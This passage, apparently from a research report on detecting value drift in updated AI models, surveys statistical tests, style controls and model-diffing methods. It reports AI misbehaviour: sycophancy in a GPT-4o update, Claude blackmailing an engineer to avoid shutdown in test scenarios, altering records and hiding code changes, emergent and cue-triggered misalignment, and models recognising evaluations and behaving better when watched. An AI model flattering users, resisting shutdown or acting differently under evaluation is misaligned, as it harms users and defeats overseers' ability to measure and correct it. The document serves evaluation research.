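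The same method detected hidden instructions. Dima and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 book reviews under each of three system prompts. One was unaltered, another ended by calling the model "the darkest and saddest LLM ever", and the third ended by calling it the brightest and happiest. Both additions also told the model to ignore them. Individual reviews looked normal, but the average sentiment score fell from 0.58 to 0.42 with the sad addition and to 0.48 with the happy one. The test gave extremely small p-values for both additions, but anyone inferring the instructions from the sentiment scores would have guessed wrongly about the happy one, because it also lowered sentiment.

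### Controlling for style

One response is to remove stylistic differences from the replies before the test. Processing both samples with the same procedure, fixed in advance, cannot create a difference where P = Q, so the false alarm rate stays the same. But it can also remove differences that the tester would want to know about.

The simplest controls strip out formatting and cut all replies to the same length. They work well when the unwanted difference is purely mechanical. For example, restoring a missing space removed most of the alarms that Zhu and colleagues found for one provider's Mistral model. But a reply's length can also depend on the model's values. In the earlier example with four replies to a stop instruction, one model no longer warned the people who needed the work, which moved 20 percentage points of probability from one set of replies to another. If the tester keeps only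 the first two words of each reply, "I stop, and I warn the people who need this work" becomes identical to "I stop", and the difference shrinks to 5 points. Comparing only replies of similar length has the same weakness, because the replies with warnings are longer.

A tester can have another language model paraphrase, translate or summarise every reply to put them all in one style, but some differences remain. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained classifiers to identify which model had written a text, and they could still identify the model after the text was translated into Chinese. Summarising each text in a paragraph cut their accuracy by more than 38% but left it well above chance.

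Rewriting can also alter the traits under test. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) used classifiers to predict authors' traits from their texts. After a language model rewrote the texts, the classifiers more often predicted strong moral concerns (a shift of 0.61 standard deviations) and agreeableness (a shift of 0.27). If a rewriter shifts the old and new replies equally, the shift cancels in the comparison. But a rewriter that makes callous replies sound considerate and leaves considerate ones unchanged narrows the difference that the test is supposed to detect.

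**Removing style directions from embeddings.** Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, used a method called linear concept erasure. Given embeddings X and labels C for an unwanted attribute, it finds the matrix A that changes the embeddings as little as possible while removing every linear trace of the attribute:

minimise E‖AX − X‖² subject to Cov(AX, C) = 0.

In one multilingual collection, language dominated the distances between documents. Erasing the language information raised the share of documents whose nearest neighbour was the correct match from 0.18 to 0.83, without reducing performance on unrelated benchmarks.

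A tester looking for drift needs style labels from a source other than the comparison itself. If the labels were "old model" and "new model", erasure would make the two average embeddings equal, and a linear-kernel test could never detect a difference. The tester could instead use pairs of replies that differ only in style, but such pairs are hard to make. Fan and colleagues warn that erasure can distort content correlated with the erased attribute.

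In the two-feature example, suppose the formal replies used as style examples also tend to be more accepting of oversight, so the tester removes the direction (0.8, 0.6) instead of pure style, (1, 0). Suppose also that an update changes style by 0.6 and does not change the value. Projecting out the wrong direction turns the shift from (0.6, 0) into about (0.22, −0.29). The tester would still get an alarm, and the value would appear to have fallen.

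**Comparing with a benignly updated model.** In the last remedy, the tester leaves the replies unchanged and compares the new model with a version of the old one that has had a harmless update of the same kind. If both have the same style shift of 0.6, style cancels out and the squared MMD falls from 0.37 to 0.01, all of which comes from the change in the value. Kaplan's comparison of a copy trained on harmful medical advice with one trained on correct advice works the same way.

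Testers can't easily tell whether the reference update was harmless. Even Kaplan's training on correct advice made Llama refuse fewer harmful requests, so a tester using that copy as the reference would miss the same drop in refusals in a new model. Building such a reference also requires training the old model, which outsiders can't do with closed models. They could instead use the distance produced by an earlier harmless update as a tolerance, but total distance doesn't distinguish style from values. With a tolerance of 0.6, the value could move by up to 0.6 without an alarm if style stayed the same.

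### Tests that react only to harm

Another approach changes the null hypothesis. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, were concerned with classifiers whose input data change after deployment. They define the risk R as the classifier's average loss, for example its error rate, and test

R_new ≤ R_old + ε,

where ε is a tolerance. However much the data change, the null hypothesis stays true unless the risk rises by more than ε.

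Their method uses labelled data from before deployment to calculate an upper confidence bound on the old risk. It updates a lower confidence bound on the new risk as new labelled cases arrive, and raises an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than ε. As with Richter and colleagues' test, the user can check after every case without inflating the false alarm rate.

The experiments show that the visible size of a change can be a poor predictor of harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then gave it images with distortions such as blur, zigzag lines or a shift in position. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, only the shift in position consistently raised the error rate enough to set off an alarm, although it looks like the mildest distortion to a human eye. An omnibus test on the images would probably detect all of these distortions.

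The method needs the correct label for each new case, or at least for some of them. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replaced the labels with a second model that predicts how large the first model's errors are. These predictions were poor, so the researchers did not average them. They chose a cut-off using labelled data and counted how often the predicted error exceeded it. The true share of large errors is then at least

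share of cases flagged − share of cases wrongly flagged.

Only the first term is observable without labels. For the second, the method uses the share of wrongly flagged cases in the old data and assumes that this share has not risen.

Across several thousand artificial shifts in four datasets, the new method caught 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were wrong. The earlier method, using predicted errors in place of true ones, caught 67%, and 41% of its alarms were wrong. For each method, a shift counted as harmful if that method would have raised an alarm given the true errors. On census data from different US states and years, the new method caught only 48% of harmful shifts, but the earlier method with predicted errors caught 1%.

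The same mathematics applies when the prompts stay fixed and the model changes. For honesty, the loss could be 1 for a dishonest reply and 0 for an honest one, with a judge replacing the second model. But a style update could break the assumption about wrongly flagged cases. Suppose the judge flags 20% of the new replies as dishonest, and wrongly flagged replies made up 3% of the old sample. Subtracting the 3% gives a minimum of 17% dishonest replies in the new sample. If the new model's wordier style has raised the share of wrongly flagged replies to 8%, the true figure may be only 12%, and the style change would again cause a false alarm, this time in the statistical sense.

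A more basic limit is that a reply, unlike a digit, has no correct label for "good values" until someone decides which values count and how to score them. A harmful-shift test for values therefore checks whether a named construct has worsened by more than a set tolerance, and like any targeted test it can miss changes in values that nobody named. A broad loss such as "overall harm" covers more but can hide changes in individual traits, as happened with the overall alignment score in Kaplan's preliminary run. Some detectors instead keep an omnibus signal alongside a measure of harm.

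### When tone expresses a value

All of these remedies assume that style and values can be separated, but a critic can reply that tone is sometimes the value itself. Flattery lies largely in how a model phrases its agreement, and deference shows in apologies and hedges. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. A tester who stripped warmth and praise from the model's responses before testing them might have removed much of the evidence.

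Research on language gives the objection some support. Rivera Soto and colleagues note that style and meaning are hard to disentangle and may overlap. Two of the features that Dima and colleagues used come from psychological studies of small stylistic choices. One estimates social status partly from pronouns, because higher-status people tend to say "I" less and "we" and "you" more. The other is meant to detect deception, which the original studies linked to fewer self-references and more negative emotion. These patterns were found in people, so a language model that says "I" less often has not necessarily become less deferential. But a tester who removes pronouns as mere style would also remove any such signal.

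Even specialists disagree about where style ends and content begins. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, note that researchers usually count sentiment as style, although turning a positive review into a negative one changes what it says. They also tested two embedding models built to capture style. Using the embeddings of simple positive or negative sentences, classifiers identified whether each sentence was about food or drink with 96% and 97% accuracy. Removing everything in such an embedding would therefore remove content as well.

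The objection is much stronger for praise, apology and expressions of certainty, which often express a value, than for bullet points and spelling conventions, which rarely do. In the stop-instruction example, the tester had named only acceptance of oversight, so the model that more often replied "Of course! Stopping right away." counted as having changed only its wording. A tester worried about servility could be looking for exactly that change, a rise in the reply from 20% to 50%.

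A tester can reduce the risk of mistaking a change in values for a change in style by listing in advance which features count as harmless and running the test with and without the control for those features. If an alarm disappears once the control removes praise, for example, the tester knows to read the passages of praise before dismissing the change as style.

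## Which value changes do named constructs miss?

A test of named constructs can miss a change in values even when its statistics are sound. An omnibus test on the same prompts would catch some of these changes and miss others.

### No test for sycophancy

A GPT-4o update had passed most of OpenAI's checks before the company completed its release on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes the model's reported reply to a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls: "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

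OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released. Offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts before release, generally looked good. A small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and no test in the release process tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

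That response was weak evidence, since people often like flattery. OpenAI suspects that the same preference helped cause the problem. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and this probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The ratings were one of several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own.

An omnibus test would almost certainly have detected the update, but OpenAI would have learned very little from that. By its own count, the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, and the test would probably have detected every one. The size of the difference might have been informative if this update had changed the replies much more than usual. But OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, and it has not published a comparison.

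OpenAI's expert testers had already given it a nonspecific warning, but it had no measurement of what had changed to weigh against the favourable results. A sycophancy test could have provided one. OpenAI could have run such a test, since public datasets for measuring sycophancy existed and its own rules prohibited sycophancy in its models. The case therefore supports testing more constructs more strongly than it supports omnibus tests.

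### Opposite movements that cancel

Even when a test includes a construct, the average score for that construct can hide a change. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, and separate copies on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then asked the models to rate themselves on a scale between authority and subversion, using four answer formats, and gave them a standard questionnaire about moral opinions. On both measures, −0.5 represents the orientation the original models tended to favour and +0.5 represents the opposite one.

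| Authority score | Original models | Trained on wrong trivia | Trained on insecure code | Both trained groups pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | −0.03 | −0.11 | +0.05 | −0.03 |
| Questionnaire | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.27 | −0.05 |

On the self-assessment, the trivia and code models moved about equally far in opposite directions, so their pooled score barely differed from the original (p = 0.766). The two trained groups did differ clearly from each other (p < 0.001). The trivia score is itself an average of opposite movements, since trivia training lowered the mid-sized model's score from 0.01 to −0.20 but raised the smallest model's from −0.14 to −0.08. On the questionnaire, which measures the same construct, the trivia models moved strongly in the opposite direction from the self-assessment, and the code models hardly moved.

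The cancellation in this study comes from pooling two kinds of training, which someone checking a single update would have no reason to do. But scores can also cancel within one model. In an invented example, 30 questions measure acceptance of oversight, and each model answers every question 50 times. The old model accepts oversight 70% of the time on each question. The new model accepts it 90% of the time on the 15 questions about being shut down, but only 50% of the time on the 15 about having its goals corrected. The average is still 70%, so a paired comparison of average scores would most likely find no change. Richter and colleagues' betting test would miss the change too, because it uses only the scores, not the prompts that produced them, and the overall share of accepting replies is the same.

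The chi-squared test from the earlier honesty example can detect this change when applied to the 30 questions. Used this way, it is an omnibus test over the questions within one construct. If nothing has changed, its sum averages about 30 and exceeds 43.8 in about 5% of tests. With this change, the sum would average about 170. An omnibus test on the full replies could also detect the change if it compares replies prompt by prompt and its kernel distinguishes acceptance from refusal.

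Averaging over several constructs can hide a change in the same way, as it did with the overall alignment score in Kaplan's preliminary run.

### Changes far from their cause

A tester who knows a model's new training data may choose constructs related to it. Those constructs can miss emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task causes misbehaviour on unrelated topics. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exchanges in which the assistant gave users insecure code they had not asked for and did not warn them. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 20% of its replies to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of its replies to 48 preregistered questions. When the researchers presented the same code as material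 for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

This control suggests that the bad code matters because of what it implies about its author. On one account, the training shifts the model's representation of the kind of character that is speaking, which influences replies on every topic. If so, a tester who checked only the quality of the model's code would miss the changes in its other replies.

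Researchers have since produced the effect with many other kinds of data, but its strength varies greatly. Kaplan cites a study of nine open models in which training on insecure code raised the share of misaligned answers only from 0.07% to 0.68%. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out test items on the same topic as the training data. They measured each change as a share of the room a behaviour had left to get worse,

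(new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate).

Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the change was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Both figures are hard to interpret because Ministral also lost some general ability, which can lower alignment scores, and the fine-tuning method left parts of Qwen's unusual architecture untouched.

Most studies of emergent misalignment still rely on Betley and colleagues' eight questions or an extended set, and these can miss the effect they were written to detect. Across the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions, but discrimination rose by 0.18 of the maximum possible increase. One mathematics dataset also gave a rate of 0.00, although deception rose by 0.31. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions. The typical pair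 differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where the two models were furthest apart, compared with about 0.07 from sampling noise. However, the eight questions tracked the overall size of a change fairly well. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so some of these differences may come from chance in training.

An omnibus test does not require the tester to guess which trait will change. Gao and colleagues' test detected that a model had been trained on code even from its continuations of Wikipedia text. But that code was ordinary, so a positive result would not show whether a model had learned from secure or insecure examples. To find out, the tester would also need to compare the model with one trained on secure code or read its replies closely.

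### Questionnaires that do not predict behaviour

Many researchers measure a model's values by asking it to rate statements about itself. The scores can be repeatable but only weakly related to how the model acts.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about habits typical of chatbots, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five stable traits, with reliability of at least 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Contreras then had 151 people rate the models' replies to ordinary requests. The average correlation between self-description and rated behaviour was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the human ratings cannot explain most of this gap, because people's ratings of the same models had an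 average correlation of 0.51 with those of AI judges. Self-descriptions predicted verbosity best, with a correlation of 0.40, while self-described caution had a correlation of −0.14 with human ratings of caution.

Other studies find a similar gap. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' answers to a standard questionnaire on ten basic values with their choices in 3,000 dilemmas taken from Reddit. The correlation was 0.32, not far below the 0.41 for people. *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry, 2026) used scenarios built directly from questionnaire statements. Models often described themselves as low in impulsiveness but leaned towards impulsive advice in the scenarios.

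More specific questions predict behaviour better under some conditions. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models what they intended to do in a particular task and then gave them the task. Within one conversation, stated intention correlated with behaviour at 0.47 for sycophancy, and answers to attitude questions correlated with behaviour at 0.67 for honesty. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy collapsed. It had probably arisen because the model's answers were still in its context when it began the task. Separate conversations are the better guide to ordinary use, because users don't give a chatbot a questionnaire before they talk to it.

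These studies mostly compare self-description with behaviour at one point in time, but a drift test needs the questionnaire score to change when behaviour changes. Vaugrante and colleagues found some evidence that it does. Across 15 versions of GPT-4.1, including originals, misaligned copies and copies given corrective training, self-rated harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the harmfulness of actual replies.

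But the self-ratings overstated the recovery. After the trivia models had trained on correct answers, their self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14, which alone would suggest that they had almost recovered, while the score for their actual replies fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. The second score counts the worst of ten replies to each prompt, so the levels are not directly comparable.

An omnibus test on the questionnaire answers would share this weakness, because it would compare the same self-descriptions. An omnibus test helps only if the prompts give the model tasks to perform.

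### Scores that training has improved

A behavioural test can also stop being informative once a developer trains on similar cases. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this with fictional scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them.

The researchers trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation, which reduced the rate to 15%. Training on replies that also explained the ethical reasons for resisting reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of such replies reduced it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations.

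A targeted test based on these scenarios would show a large improvement in values, even though the model had mostly learned how to act in one kind of story. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. They saw a similar pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios of this kind, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios.

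An omnibus test on the same scenarios would not correct the mistake, because it would detect the same change in the same replies. A good score is more informative when the test prompts differ from the training data. The researchers also trained Claude on a small set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. This produced the same improvement on the blackmail-style scenarios with about one twenty-eighth as much training text, and the model also did better in the audits.

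### Adding constructs after each failure

A defender of targeted tests can reply that each failure shows developers which construct to test for next time. For example, after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch.

Testing a longer list of constructs requires a manageable increase in data. If a tester checks 20 independent constructs at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Lowering the threshold for each construct to 0.25% brings the overall chance back below 5%. Detecting a shift of a given size with the same power then takes about 1.9 times as many replies per construct. This is much smaller than the sixfold increase in the earlier example, where an omnibus test spread its power over 100 features.

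The record since April 2025 is less encouraging. In August 2025, more than three months after OpenAI's announcement, the chat version of GPT-5 was still flattering users in the long conversations that Kirgis and colleagues analysed. OpenAI may have tested only shorter conversations, or seen the problem and accepted it. Later the habit of mentioning goblins spread without causing a failure on any evaluation. Similarly, after developers had made progress on the blackmail scenarios, Anthropic described new failures in simulated workplaces, such as altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. Researchers found these by exploring many situations, which suggests that they can define new constructs before real users are harmed.

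Waiting for failures works best when people notice them quickly and the developer can undo them. The GPT-4o update met both conditions, though even a few days mattered for a product with about 500 million weekly users. A model that deceives people skilfully, or only rarely, may never prompt a complaint. Each new construct can also become a training target, as the blackmail scenarios did, so testers need to withhold some questions from the model's developers.

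### Prompts that hide the change

Both kinds of test fail when a changed model behaves well on the prompts they use. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of replies to the usual eight questions were misaligned. The researchers then asked the same questions with a system prompt telling the model to format its answer as Python code, and the rate rose to 25.0%. With the same system prompt, the rate was 22.3% for a model whose training data contained only 20% insecure code.

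The cue can be ordinary. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned replies to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its replies were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

An omnibus test on the usual questions might well detect a change here, since fine-tuning tends to alter a model's wording. But almost none of the replies would be misaligned, so even a careful reader would probably conclude that the change was benign. Kaplan's Qwen model presented the same problem when its reasoning was turned on.

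The test itself can be the cue that changes a model's behaviour. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rank the evaluation as more test-like 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, 89% of the time. In each of the three commercial model families they studied, the newest model did best. The study measured whether models can recognise evaluations when asked, so it does not show that they think about this unprompted or act on it.

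The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reports that in the original blackmail experiments, Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test and more when it stated that the situation was real. The scenarios that seemed most real may have differed in other ways, so this does not establish that the belief caused the difference. Experiments that edit a model's written reasoning test this more directly, but their results conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which doing so had at most a small effect on the answers of open reasoning models.

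A model's ability to recognise tests could mislead a drift test in two ways. If an updated model keeps its old behaviour whenever it recognises a test and behaves worse elsewhere, the old and new replies to the test prompts come from the same distribution, and no comparison of them can reveal the change. If only the ability to recognise tests improves, the scores can change while the model's dispositions stay the same. For example, a model might misbehave on 2% of the prompts it recognises as tests and 20% of the others. If the share it recognises rises from 50% to 90%, its measured misbehaviour falls from 11% to 3.8%. The results of a targeted test would wrongly suggest that the model's values had improved, and an omnibus test could show only that its replies had changed.

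Kaplan checked for this problem and found that the models drifted no less on the questions that looked most like tests than on the others. This is reassuring about two small open models, but larger models tend to be better at recognising tests. Kaplan also notes that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

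## After an alarm, how can one find out what changed?

After an omnibus test raises an alarm, the tester still has to describe what changed and then check that the description is right. Researchers call the search for such descriptions model diffing. The p-value does not identify the cause of the alarm, since a value of 0.001 could come from a model that has begun to deceive its users or from one that has stopped using bullet points.

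### Reading the replies behind the alarm

The simplest approach is to read the replies that contributed most to the test result. The witness function, which scores how much more a text resembles the old replies than the new ones, gives a ranking. Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2021), in *A Witness Two-Sample Test*, start from the fact that the squared MMD is the difference between the two models' average witness values:

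MMD² = E_P[f*] − E_Q[f*].

Old replies with high values and new replies with low values therefore account for most of the difference. In the earlier example with four replies, "I disagree" scored 0.75 and both copies of "You agree" scored −0.75, so the tester would read those first. With a classifier two-sample test, the tester can read the replies that the classifier labels most confidently.

This ranking is misleading if the tester reads the same replies used to calculate the witness function. With the exact-match kernel and no two replies alike, every old reply scores above zero and every new one below it, even if the model has not changed. Kübler and colleagues learn the witness function from one part of the data and compare its averages for old and new replies in the rest. In their experiments, this test was about as powerful as, or more powerful than, MMD tests with learned kernels.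 A tester who reads only replies from the second part avoids the problem.

Like the test, the ranking is sensitive to style. In the earlier two-feature example, an update moved style by 0.6 standard deviations and a value by 0.1, so the ranking gives style six times as much weight as the value. If the two scores are independent and normally distributed, the 5% of new replies most typical of the new model average about 2.0 standard deviations above the new model's mean on style, but only 0.3 above it on the value. A reader would see the formatting and could easily miss the change in the value. Comparing replies with similar style scores would help, but only if the tester already has a way to measure style.

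### Asking a language model to describe the differences

Reading thousands of replies closely is impractical for people, so researchers have used language models to do it. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected one reply from each of two models to each of 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots. Their method has four steps.

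1. For each prompt, the model Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between the two replies and notes which model shows each property more strongly.
2. An embedding model turns each listed difference into a vector, and an algorithm groups similar vectors into clusters. The method hides the models' names first, so that "Model A is wordier" and "Model B is wordier" end up together.
3. Gemini summarises each cluster as one testable hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers".
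4. The method assigns the hypothesis to whichever model most of the cluster's differences named. It discards the cluster if that model accounts for less than 65% of them.

The researchers then checked the hypotheses on 500 other prompts. A judge saw both replies in random order and decided which one fitted the hypothesis better, or that neither did. The frequency of a hypothesis is the share of prompts on which the judge chose a reply, and its accuracy is the share of those choices that matched the predicted model. Earlier work combined the two into one number, equivalent to

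frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1).

This gives 0.1 to a behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model. It also gives 0.1 to one that appears on every prompt but identifies the right model only 55% of the time. The rare but reliable difference may matter much more to a tester worried about values.

Kempf and colleagues compared their method with one from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature represents something a person can recognise. In this method, a separate "reader" model processes both models' replies, so the tester doesn't need access to either model's internals. The method finds the features whose frequency differs most between the two sets of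 replies, and a language model turns them into hypotheses.

The original version counts a hypothesis as valid if a judge finds the property in the expected set over one percentage point more often than in the other set. That threshold is lenient. If a property appears in 10% of replies and the tester has 1,000 replies from each model, a hypothesis about that property would pass about 23% of the time even if the model had not changed.

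The two methods performed about equally well overall. On two models that researchers had fine-tuned to behave in a known way, both methods had an average accuracy above 87%. On two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language-model method averaged 63% and the autoencoder method 72%. The language-model method described behaviour more broadly, while the autoencoder method often pointed to particular words or symbols. The table gives some of the language-model method's findings.

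| Models compared | Difference found | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before and after training on risky financial advice | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
| Same | Gives much shorter replies | 94% | 83% |
| Gemma, before and after training to assume that the user is a woman | States false or invented facts | 72% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stable and preview versions | Uses tables | 97% | 11% |

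The harmful advice showed up on only 17 of the 500 prompts, so sorting the findings by frequency would have put it far below reply length. Both methods detected real side effects of the training, such as shorter and more repetitive replies, but missed the behaviour that the training was meant to produce, which was assuming that the user was a woman. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing this assumption. Even on those, both the original and the trained model assumed a female user less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between them.

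### Comparing token scores and internal features

A change that is visible in a model's calculations may not show in its replies. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the raw scores that two versions of a model give to every possible next token as they read the same ordinary web text. The method finds the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, then counts which tokens appear most often across all positions. It can detect a token that neither version was likely to write.

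They tried this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models (the models that score replies during training), and then to hide them. The method found words related to at least a third of these beliefs. For example, "chocolate" ranked high because one of the beliefs was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing it. For Spanish or multilingual text, the method found words about colours, which matched a belief about replies in Spanish.

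However, a word is only a clue. The list also included "Kotlin", the name of a programming language, but the word alone doesn't reveal the belief that reward models penalise one feature of Kotlin code. Kocher and colleagues recommend the method as a first pass to guide further investigation.

A crosscoder compares activations directly. It extends the sparse autoencoder to two models, learning one set of features that reconstructs the activations of both. A feature that helps to reconstruct only one model's activations may reflect a difference between them. Standard crosscoders tend to miss such features, because training favours those useful for both models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) therefore reserves some features for each model. In an artificial test where the true differences were known, this found more of them but usually also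 produced more false positives.

They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. The features they found included alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and the DeepSeek model, American exceptionalism in Llama, and refusal on copyright grounds in GPT-OSS.

To validate the features, the researchers used steering, which adds or subtracts a feature's direction in a model's activations while the model writes. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it wrote propaganda when they strengthened the party-alignment feature and gave a more truthful answer when they weakened it. Strengthening the copyright feature made GPT-OSS refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. To check that each feature was exclusive to one model, the researchers used a separately trained linear map to translate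 it into the other model's activations, then steered both models. A judge rated how similar the effects were, and all of these features received the highest exclusivity score.

Jiralerspong and Bricken note that most features their method marked as exclusive did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. They recommend using the method for screening and then verifying what it finds. Results also varied between training runs. The broad party-alignment feature appeared with all three random seeds, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared with only two.

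The method is also less suited to value drift than these findings suggest. In preliminary experiments, it had difficulty isolating differences between a model and its fine-tuned version, which is the comparison a tester most often needs after an update. One difficulty is that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents an existing feature, and current methods cannot distinguish this from a new feature appearing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal workings, and advise treating features that seem exclusive to one model as hypotheses.

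### Forcing a choice between values

Ordinary prompts seldom make a model choose between values, so a tester can write prompts that do. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale to find flaws in model specifications, the documents in which companies say how their models should behave.

They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write a request for each pair that set its two values against each other. One request asked whether an internet company should charge poorer communities less, which sets social equity against business effectiveness. Because a model can often sidestep a neutral question, they also wrote versions in which the user already favoured one side.

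Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. For each request, Claude Opus 4 wrote a scale of possible replies from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), and a judge placed the actual replies on that scale. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each of the two values and used the larger one as the measure of disagreement. They treated 1.5 or more as high disagreement. A standard deviation cannot exceed half the range, so high disagreement means that at least two models differed by 3 points or more. For a tester comparing only an old and a new version, the same threshold would be equivalent to a gap of 3 points or more.

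Of more than 300,000 scenarios, over 220,000 produced a significant difference between at least two models, and over 70,000 produced strong divergence across most of the models. The first figure is less striking than it sounds, because twelve models form 66 pairs and a difference in any one pair counts. On the pricing question, Claude Opus 4's response favored lower prices in poorer areas, while GPT-4.1's stressed profitability. In the high-disagreement scenarios, responses from Claude models gave more weight to ethical responsibility, and those from OpenAI models gave more weight to efficiency.

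The list is useful to a tester investigating an alarm mainly because it covers thousands of values that the tester might never have thought to name. Each score also refers to a value instead of to wording in general. But the figures don't show how often models would differ in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to provoke disagreement. The list also leans towards values that Claude expresses, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using mostly Claude models as judges could add bias.

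A difference on these prompts is not always a fault in the new model, because an update may change how a model resolves a conflict between principles that its developer never settled. In scenarios where five OpenAI models disagreed most, all five broke OpenAI's specification 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. In many of these cases, the specification's principles conflicted or were ambiguous. Three models that judged compliance also agreed only moderately.

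### Why a finding needs fresh data

Every method in this section examines many possible differences and picks out the largest. This selection exaggerates the size of those picked, because a difference is more likely to be picked if chance has inflated it.

Suppose a tester measures 200 values in an old and a new model, and each measured change has a standard error of 4 percentage points. The table shows the expected results for the value with the largest measured fall, first if no values changed and then if the true changes are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 3 points.

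| | Nothing has changed | Values have really changed |
|---|---|---|
| Largest measured fall | 11 points | 14 points |
| Expected fall for the same value on fresh data | 0 points | 5 points |

In the first case, a fall of 11 points would have a one-sided p-value of about 0.003 if the tester had measured only that value. Among 200 values, we would expect chance alone to produce a fall this large. In the second case, the measured changes have a variance of 3² + 4² = 25, of which only 9 comes from real changes. The expected true fall is therefore 9/25 of the measured one, or about 5 points.

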